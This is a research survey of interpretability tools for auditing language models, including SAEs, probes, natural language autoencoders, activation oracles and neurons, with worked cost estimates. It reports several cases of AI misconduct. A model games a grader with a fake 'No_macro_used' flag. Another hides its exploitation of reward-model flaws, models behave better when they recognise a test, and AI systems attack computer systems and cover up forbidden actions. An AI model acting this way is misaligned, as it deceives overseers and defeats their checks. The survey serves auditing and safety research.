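| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

When the model's explanations were truthful, asking it worked best. Otherwise the most useful method was relevance patching, which estimates how strongly each part of the input affects the decision. The SAE latents never improved accuracy, even though the researchers ranked them by their estimated effect. In a separate analysis, scores derived from the SAE were no better than chance at distinguishing facts the rule used from facts it didn't use. An SAE can show that the activations represent a car's colour without showing whether the colour affects the model's decision.

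*Pando* tests a narrower skill than an audit does. The agent knows that a rule exists and which ten facts the rule might use, so it doesn't have to discover an unexpected danger. The SAEs again came from the original model. Still, GPT-5.1 gained accuracy from relevance patching, which makes it less likely that the agent was unable to use information from inside a model.

### How planting affects an audit

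Two models can be trained to show the same behaviour equally strongly, yet one can be much easier to audit. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in models with about one billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They produced 61 models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. AuditBench also varied the training method but did not match the strength of the behaviour, so some of the differences between its classes may reflect how often the models showed the behaviour.

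The tools' success at recovering quirks varied widely, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to recover often differed from one quirk to another. Quirks were often hardest to recover when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training data instead of adding them afterwards. They were harder still to recover in 96 further models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's replies. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 per cent in those trained by imitation. This may be because invented training data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the activations, whereas the replies used for imitation contain the quirk as part of ordinary writing. Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of the main comparison because they found so little valid signal from them.

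These results suggest that planted behaviours can make an audit too easy. Planting can also damage the model in ways that make some tools look worse. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models that had learned to answer only yes or no. Their general chat score was 85.7 per cent of the original Gemma's, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from Gemma's. Retraining the models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Wang, Bau and Wallace did not report the same link for SAEs, so it is unclear whether the damage explains the poor SAE result in *Pando*.

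The first account of AuditBench reported how strongly the models showed their planted behaviours but not what else the training had changed. After correcting the KTO error, Sheshadri and colleagues tested three of the retrained models and found that they kept 95.4 per cent of the original Llama's ability to follow instructions. The models also sometimes invented facts or went off topic. An agent could waste time investigating these side effects, and finding one that was a real fault would not raise its score.

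### Tests on natural behaviour

The clearest way to avoid these problems is to study behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* describes a system that looks for surprising replies to real users' prompts, then finds their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code in which a function took two numbers, named "max" and "min". The model gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 replies. The names had misled it, since the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies after the system renamed the numbers "a" and "b".

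The researchers used such experiments to test interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. It could call a tool up to five times before answering. Each call to the SAE tool let it choose up to 32 tokens and see the 15 most active latents at each, with their descriptions.

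This setup removes several of AuditBench's limitations, since the agent was much stronger, it could apply the SAE to the text it was investigating, and the SAE belonged to the same unaltered model. The SAE still did not help. Across 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, it changed the AUROC by between −0.005 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Activation oracles did no better, nor did natural-language autoencoders, a newer tool that describes activations in prose. Two other predictor models gave similar results, and an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings produced no gain.

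The tools' output usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but rarely connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. This may explain why such tools look better on planted behaviours. Narrow training can make a concept active even when it is unrelated to the prompt, and an auditor can notice that it is out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is often a phrase already visible in the prompt, so seeing it again among the latents adds little.

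The test covers explaining a behaviour that someone has already noticed. It doesn't measure whether an SAE can draw attention to a behaviour. An auditor who can edit the prompt also has no need to predict the result. The researchers examined a common defence of interpretability tools, that they are useful for suggesting hypotheses even if they cannot confirm them. They took four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and gave older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. For every case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. Four cases are too few to settle whether the defence holds, but they show that a tool's hypothesis should be compared with what a language model would have guessed without the tool.

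*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes a method that fine-tunes a few parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. This method has had more success with natural behaviour. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run, but ordinary test prompts did not reveal this. Training only 5 per cent of the adjustable parameters on examples of the false claim produced 64 per cent of the effect of training them all. The same limited training had no effect for angry outbursts or for recommending hard drugs, which a large search of prompts had not found in the model. But that search had already found the false claims about code, so the researchers knew which behaviour to test for.

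## Audits of Claude models before release, and newer unsupervised tools

Anthropic also inspects the activations of its own models before release. Nobody has planted a behaviour in these models for the auditors to find, and a capable model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, misbehaved 0 per cent of the time on tests of misaligned behaviour, but it sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The score could therefore mean that the model was well behaved, or that it recognised that it was being tested.

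Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks published with the model, includes a white-box investigation of evaluation awareness. The researchers compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training, then suppressed the ones linked to evaluation awareness. According to a summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model became more aware of evaluations during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. SAE latents related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, activated more often over the same period.

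Anyone could tell from the model's replies alone that it sometimes suspected a test. The SAE added evidence that this awareness had grown during training and was present even when the model didn't mention it. Like OpenAI's search for the "toxic persona" latent, this analysis compared versions of a model.

The researchers then used steering to test whether the awareness affected behaviour. When they subtracted a direction from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. The news site Transformer, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, reports that the model also mentioned being tested much less often, and that misbehaviour increased in some scenarios but not all. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that it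 had also improved in tests it could not recognise because identical situations could arise in real use. Recognising the tests therefore explains part of the good score but probably not most of it.

Hua and Transformer describe this steering as acting on the SAE's latents. An auditor who knows the concept can get a steering vector without an SAE by writing two prompts that differ only in that concept and subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's. Anthropic used this method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 a few months later, comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with a matched control prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the procedure.

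Besides their low cost, matched prompts let the auditor control what differs between them and leave safety out of it. Subtracting a latent for AI safety, by contrast, might increase misbehaviour by weakening the model's disposition to act safely, even if the model still represented the situation as a test. The control that matched prompts give is imperfect, because telling a model that it is being tested may also make it more cautious. Still, this advantage fits Nanda's view that SAEs are better at suggesting a concept than at changing one already known.

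Evaluation awareness has remained a concern in later models. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An SAE represents an activation as a list of latents, and someone has to work out what each latent means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produces a description in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training needs no labels, because the original activation shows how good the reconstruction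 is:

loss = average of ‖x − R(z)‖²

Here x is the activation, z is the verbaliser's text, and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5, and the NLA's error is 0.15, then the FVE is 0.7.

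Both models start as copies of the model under audit, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activations come from. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt. An unmodified copy isn't trained to read an activation there and writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both models on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 writes these by reading a snippet of text and describing what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of it. The verbaliser learns to produce the description from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. After this training, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

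The main training then improves both models together. The reconstructor learns by regression, with the description as input and the original activation as the target. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser by rewarding descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. The NLAs in the study reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true or readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In early runs that skipped the summaries, some text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers checked the final NLAs for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that it depends mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

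### What the descriptions contributed to the Opus 4.6 audit

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training examples with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to long before it did so, and rarely mentioned others.

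The training data confirmed the hypothesis, but an auditor might have reached it without an NLA. In the test of natural behaviour described earlier, older Claude models often guessed the published causes of four such cases from descriptions of the behaviour alone.

In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied on its own result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

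They checked this explanation with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE latent contributes to an output. A latent for numbers ending in 91, which had been active since the model read the question, contributed more to the output than one for numbers ending in 92. The SAE was useful because it let them test a specific claim about how the model reached its answer, which they could not do with a description of one activation.

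In a more worrying case, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was told during training to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The model's NLA described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model had written nothing about misleading anyone.

### Measuring awareness that a model doesn't mention

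The researchers also used the NLA to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and marked the transcript as showing awareness if the description of any of them referred to a test.

This rule marked two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. It also marked more than 5 per cent of the transcripts in ten of 16 sets of evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Because one positive result is enough to mark a transcript, small error rates add up. If each of 50 independent descriptions had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the rule would wrongly mark about 5 per cent of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

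Nobody can observe what a model believes about its situation, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. The measure rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it the same, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

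The measure is better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model suspects it is being tested. On a blackmail scenario, it detected this suspicion less often than the model expressed it in its replies, apparently because the measure used 50 tokens from a reply of several thousand and often missed the short passage where the model mentioned a test. Even the descriptions of tokens near that passage did not mention a test.

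Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes might also detect a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. This is now a known-target question, because an auditor can label tests and ordinary conversations. A probe would also take far less compute to run on every token. The auditor would have to check that the probe had learned more than the usual format of a test, because benchmark questions often look different from real requests. Asking the model whether it had been in a test would be simpler still, but a deceptive model might lie, and even an honest one might work it out only when asked.

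### Invented detail

NLA descriptions often include plainly false claims about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description had the right subject but mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage did not refer to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

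Two checks help somewhat in telling true claims from false ones. True claims are more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so the researchers give repeated claims more weight. Deleting a true claim from a description also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any particular claim is true.

The researchers could measure these errors because they could compare the descriptions with the original text. They have no such record for checking a claim that the model is trying to mislead a grader. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe or an SAE encoder performs a much simpler calculation and has less scope to add information that isn't in the activation.

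Changing the description and observing the model's behaviour gives stronger evidence. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet from Anthropic's earlier study of how a model plans a rhyme. The line ends in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed the references to rabbits to mice, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. With enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd phrases, so the description had captured something the model used, but not its whole plan.

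### NLAs and SAEs in the same audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the model from Anthropic's hidden-objective game, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an investigator agent. They used a version of the model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The documents planted in its training data described an invented Oxford study of 52 reward-model flaws, and the model had learned to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. The agent had to show that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws, not just find a few of its strange habits.

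In earlier work with such agents, an SAE helped only when its training data included the planted documents, so it may have served mainly as a way to search for them. To avoid this, the researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA on general data and applied them to the same layer of the model.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
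| None | agents could find the root cause | no reliable gain |
| The first-stage data only, including the planted documents | no gain, because search alone worked well | no reliable gain |
| All the training data | more agents found the root cause | no reliable gain |

In a typical audit that succeeded without access to training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then applied the NLA to the reply. Some of the resulting descriptions labelled the behaviour a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so the agent could use it to find this habit but not what connected it to the model's other habits.

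The agent was less successful when it could search all the training data than when it could search only the first-stage data. It seemed to assume that the problem had arisen late in training, and it searched mostly the later data when that was available. With only the first-stage data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the planted documents almost immediately. An auditor with the right data and a good idea of what to search for may therefore not need an SAE or an NLA.

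The NLA had one important advantage in this comparison. Its two parts began as copies of the altered model, so their weights already contained what that model had learned from the planted documents. The SAE's encoder and decoder contained no such information. The verbaliser's mentions of reward-model bias may therefore have come from its own weights as well as from the activation. An auditor who only wants to find the hidden objective can use information from either source, and would probably start an NLA from the audited model anyway. But the result doesn't show that a written description captures an activation more faithfully than an SAE does.

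The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through produced text about individual habits but not about reward models, so an auditor who had trained only on the later layer could have missed the connection. NLAs helped the agent explain habits it had already seen, but did not significantly increase the number it found.

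These results are more favourable to NLAs than those on natural behaviour, where NLAs did not help a stronger agent predict which edits to a prompt would change a reply. The two tests differ, but the hidden-objective model may also suit NLAs unusually well. Its training linked many separate habits to one explicit idea, which the verbaliser could put into words. A behaviour that arises by accident may not stem from any such idea.

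An NLA also requires a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, but audits often involve longer ones. An NLA seems to work on other fine-tuned versions of the same model, so several audits could use the same one, but the researchers did not study this carefully.

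### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also puts the contents of an activation into words, but it does so in answer to an auditor's question, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. Researchers train it on activations from conversations where they know the answer, for example because an earlier instruction set the topic. An oracle takes less preparation than a probe because it doesn't need labelled examples of each new property, but it needs more direction than an NLA because the auditor must know what to ask.

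Oracles were among the stronger white-box tools in AuditBench. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA training would improve them by turning verbalisers for Opus 4.6 into oracles. These did better than oracles made directly from Opus 4.6. But simpler preparatory training, in which the model learns to reproduce the words just before an activation, often worked about as well and took less compute.

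Changing the wording of a question could move the oracles' scores by 10 per cent in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but false answers. When the researchers asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it produced an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Such errors can be harder to notice when the question suggests a plausible answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian can produce such an answer from the question alone, so an unprompted mention of Russian by an NLA is stronger evidence. These oracles were trained on one narrow set of questions and answers, so better training might reduce both the sensitivity to wording and the false answers.

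### Neurons without a dictionary

Researchers developed SAEs partly because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Two groups challenged that view in autumn 2026. If they are right, an auditor may be able to read some concepts directly from the model without training an SAE.

When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines this output as well as the texts that activate the neuron. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on seemingly unrelated texts about a password-cracking tool and about the Gospels. In both cases it contributes the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

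*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata at Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron, and the two sides can have different roles. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

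Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, such as how weak an activation can be and still count. Researchers had already found that people see patterns in random directions about as often as in a model's own coordinates, so a neuron's description needs to predict something new. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests descriptions by using them to predict when neurons will be active, with random directions as a baseline.

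In the second part of their study, published on 23 November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examine whether neurons are useful in safety work. To detect a specific danger, they or a Claude agent choose a neuron by reading its description, the passages that activate it most and a readout of what it contributes to the output. They then use the neuron as a detector, without training it on any examples.

| Use | Result for neurons |
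|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steering | about as good as trained methods |
| Auditing fine-tuned models | helped to find hidden behaviours |

A neuron is therefore a reasonable first detector when an auditor has no labelled examples of a known danger. Once there are enough examples to train a linear probe, the probe will usually be better. A neuron chosen by its description may also stay inactive when the model itself lies, as SAE latents for deception did.

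Neurons have a further advantage when an auditor compares two versions of a model. An SAE trained on the original model may lack a latent for something learned during fine-tuning, which may be a problem for the SAE tool in AuditBench. Neurons are part of both versions, so the auditor can compare each one with its counterpart. Shone and Dunlap did this for models with hidden triggers, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. Like other comparisons between versions, the method requires the earlier model, and it has so far worked on behaviours that researchers planted.

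Shone and Dunlap also used the neurons to study unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. In public models that developers had trained to forget material about cyberattacks, most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who relied on the models' low test scores might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

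### Where developers still use SAEs

Anthropic still uses SAEs in its audits. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. Its latents included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The auditors used gradients to estimate which latents influenced the model's output, rather than relying only on which were most active. The AuditBench tool had ranked latents by activity, so its poor results may not apply to SAEs used this way.

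Anthropic also continues to develop SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) introduced a new variant, turn-averaged SAEs, and described SAEs as a valuable tool. The company asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

In the 3 December announcement that the interpretability team was turning from full decomposition to practical work, Lindsey says the team's main practical aims are to detect misalignment that models don't express in words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators needed to know what had led to those decisions. They may not be able to find out from the models' written reasoning, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's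 reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic increasingly bases its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, though these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Probes were previously used for this kind of monitoring. An auditor choosing between a probe and an SAE therefore has to consider several other methods too, and the best choice depends on what the auditor already knows.

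If auditors know which danger to look for and have examples of it, a linear probe is still the obvious detector, and a vector from matched prompts is a simple way to test its effect on behaviour. If they know the danger but have no examples, an oracle or a few well-chosen neurons may be enough for a first look. If they have only a strange transcript, an NLA can suggest explanations in plain language, which they can test by editing the prompt or searching the training data.

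This leaves a smaller role for SAEs than their defenders had hoped. An existing SAE can scan far more text than an NLA can, and its latents can help check whether the model reached its answer in the way an NLA's description suggests. These are good reasons to use an existing SAE, but whether they justify training a new one depends on how many audits the cost can be spread across.

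## What an audit costs with each method, worked through on one model

Google has published enough about Gemma 2 9B and its SAEs for an outsider to estimate what each method costs on that model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) reports that the model has 42 layers, activations of 3,584 numbers, and 9.24 billion parameters, including 0.92 billion for the vocabulary. Each token requires about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a full pass takes about 18.5 billion operations per token, not counting the smaller number needed to compare tokens with one another. An auditor who reads activations at layer 20, as most of the comparisons on this model did, can stop halfway through the layers, after about 8.3 billion operations per token.

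### Training a probe

Assume that the auditor has 4,000 labelled prompts, about as many as Google DeepMind used for training in its harmful-intent test, and that they average 300 tokens because some contain long jailbreaks. Reading their activations takes

4,000 × 300 × 8.3 billion ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁶ operations

Fitting the probe adds almost no computation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard approximation that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A probe has 3,585 parameters and is trained on one activation per prompt, so even 1,000 rounds of training on all 4,000 prompts take only about 9 × 10¹⁰ operations. One run of the model also produces activations at every layer it reaches, so an auditor can train a probe at each of them with little extra computation.

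### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE with 131,072 latents has 3,584 × 131,072 ≈ 470 million weights in its encoder and the same number in its decoder, or about 940 million in total. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs of this size on 8 billion tokens each.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the activations | 8 billion × 8.3 billion | 6.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training the SAE | 6 × 0.94 billion × 8 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ |
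| Total | | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |

The SAE therefore takes about 11,000 times as much computing as the probe. For other models and dictionaries, the same reasoning gives

operations = T × (2N + 12dm)

where T is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters up to the chosen layer, d the width of the activations and m the number of latents. A dictionary with a million latents, which Lieberum and colleagues trained on 16 billion tokens, comes to about 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations.

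The difference is less dramatic in money, because both methods cost little compared with a week of a researcher's pay. Google's eight TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds, so 8 billion tokens would take them about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. Reading activations at the same speed would add about 290 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the SAE costs about $970 and the probe about 9 cents.

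The full Gemma Scope suite took a lot of computing to train because it contains more than 2,000 SAEs. In their announcement of the suite, Lieberum and colleagues put the total at about 15 per cent of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B. That model has 9.24 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens, so by the six-operations rule it took 4.4 × 10²³ operations, and the suite took about 6.7 × 10²². In their paper, they instead compare the suite to a fifth of the computing for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. That gives nearly the same number, 6.3 × 10²².

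The estimate for one SAE fits these totals. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents at three places in each of the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. If the versions were spread evenly across the suite, there were about five at each place, or about 630 in all. At 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations each, these would account for about 2.8 × 10²² operations, which leaves enough of the total for the million-latent SAEs and the SAEs for other models.

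Training SAEs can require a lot of storage. Each activation takes up 3,584 × 4 bytes, so 8 billion of them fill about 104 tebibytes, close to the roughly 100 that Lieberum and colleagues report for one place in the model. Their whole suite of SAEs needed about 20 pebibytes. They stored the activations so that they could train several SAEs on them, and calculated that storage for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as computing them again. An auditor who needs only one SAE and has already chosen its settings can compute activations during training and store none.

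The successor suite, for the Gemma 3 models, was larger still. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as before, and more than a trillion trained parameters. These totals include networks other than SAEs, so they don't show that a single SAE has become more expensive. In the accompanying technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) still describe comprehensive SAE suites as costly compared with probing.

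### Running costs

After training, a probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activation. The SAE's encoder repeats that whole calculation for each of its 131,072 latents.

| Detector | Operations per token | Share of the model's own pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | about 7,000 | 0.00004% |
| One latent | about 7,000 | 0.00004% |
| 16 latents | about 115,000 | 0.0006% |
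| Full encoder | 0.94 billion | 5% |

The figures for 1 and 16 latents apply only if each latent's value can be calculated separately. This is true of the Gemma Scope SAEs, in which every latent has its own learned threshold. In an SAE that keeps only the K largest values, an auditor has to calculate every latent to know whether any one of them is active. An auditor who plans to use a few latents as a permanent monitor should therefore prefer an SAE with separate thresholds.

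An open-ended search needs the full encoder, because nobody knows in advance which latents will matter. A 5 per cent addition is acceptable in an audit, but it is about five times what Anthropic's whole production monitor adds to the cost of running Claude. The encoder's weights also take up memory, though Lieberum and colleagues found that storing them at half the usual precision made a negligible difference.

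### People's time

To build a labelled set, someone has to decide what counts as a positive example, collect examples of both classes, and remove patterns that would let a probe tell the classes apart without detecting the property being tested. Smith and colleagues did not report how long this took for their harmful-intent test. The auditor must do this work for each new question, but can reuse the finished set on any model.

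With an SAE, the auditor has to find out what the latents mean. If a person spent one minute on each of 131,072 latents, this would take almost 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Language models now do most of it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, estimate that their method costs $200 per million latents using the open model Llama 3.1 70B. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes latents in a structured notation instead of ordinary prose, reports a cost of $65 or $1,088 for a dictionary of about 25,000 latents, depending on the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents, including $45 to check the descriptions. The table applies these rates to a dictionary of 131,072 latents.

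| Method | Cost per latent | Whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Description by Llama 3.1 70B | $0.0002 | $26 |
| Structured description by GPT-4o mini | $0.0026 | $340 |
| Structured description by GPT-4o | $0.044 | $5,700 |
| Description plus automatic check | $0.093 | $12,100 |

In 2024, EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo works, estimated that describing 1.5 million latents would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

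The cheapest descriptions need checking, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that some are wrong. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent tested each description on 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 that should not, then revised it. Depending on the language model, the revised description scored better than the original for 64 to 83 per cent of latents. An auditor can save money by describing the whole dictionary cheaply and testing only the descriptions of latents that look relevant, but a wrong initial description could cause the auditor to miss a relevant latent.

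Some latents never get a usable description. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through a Gemma 2 9B SAE with about 131,000 latents, 15 per cent never activated. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure fell to 1 per cent. An auditor therefore has to choose the text for this step carefully, especially since a latent for a rare danger is likely to activate only rarely.

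### How many questions an SAE must serve

The total cost of answering n known-target questions is

total cost = F + c × n

where F is the fixed cost and c the cost per question. A probe's fixed cost is close to zero, because both methods need the same access to the model. The SAE breaks even when

n = F / (c_probe − c_SAE)

For each question, an SAE saves at most the 10¹⁶ operations needed to train a probe, so it would have to be used for at least 11,000 questions to save as much computation as its own training takes. That is far more than any audit includes, so the SAE can be cost-effective only if it saves people's time.

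Nobody has published how many hours either method takes, so the table uses two sets of assumptions, one favorable to the SAE and one not. Both value a researcher's time at $100 an hour.

| | Generous to the SAE | Less generous |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $1,000 (one training run) | $10,000 (ten runs) |
| Describing the latents | $100 | $12,100 |
| Engineering | $4,000 (40 hours) | $16,000 (160 hours) |
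| Fixed cost, F | $5,100 | $38,100 |
| Each question with a probe | $2,000 (20 hours) | $600 (6 hours) |
| Each question with the SAE | $1,000 (10 hours) | $500 (5 hours) |
| Break-even | 5.1 questions | 381 questions |

In the generous case, the auditor spends 20 hours on each labelled set. With the SAE, the auditor spends five hours finding suitable latents and another five building a small test set, so the SAE is cheaper from the sixth question on. In the less generous case, a language model writes most of the labelled examples, so the SAE saves little labour.

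The break-even point depends much more on the difference in hours per question than on the price of computing. In the generous case, doubling the price of computing would raise the break-even point only from 5.1 to 6.1 questions. If each question took 19 hours with the SAE instead of 10, it would rise to 51.

The SAE never breaks even if the auditor needs a full labelled set to choose the latents, because it then saves no labour and only adds its fixed cost. This was true of most of the experiments that compared SAE probes with linear probes. The formula also applies only if both methods are equally accurate, so it can't be used for a case like Rakuten's, where the choice was based on accuracy.

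### What changes the sum

A free public dictionary removes most of the fixed cost. Besides Google's suites, auditors can use the SAEs from *Llama Scope* (2024), which were released partly to spare others redundant training, and those from Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Kantamneni and colleagues note that Neuronpedia already has the infrastructure for describing latents automatically. With these resources, an SAE could be cheaper from the first question under either set of assumptions. But these dictionaries are for open models. An auditor of a closed model depends on its developer to train an SAE or give access to the activations.

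Further training of the model makes an existing SAE less accurate, but the auditor rarely has to train a new one from scratch. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the chat version as SAEs trained on it directly, measured by how well the model predicted text from the reconstructions. The auditor can also finetune the SAE, as Smith and colleagues did with chat data and McDougall and colleagues did for all their chat SAEs. Finetuning on a twentieth of the original tokens would cost about $50. Either way, the SAE may still lack a latent for whatever the new training added.

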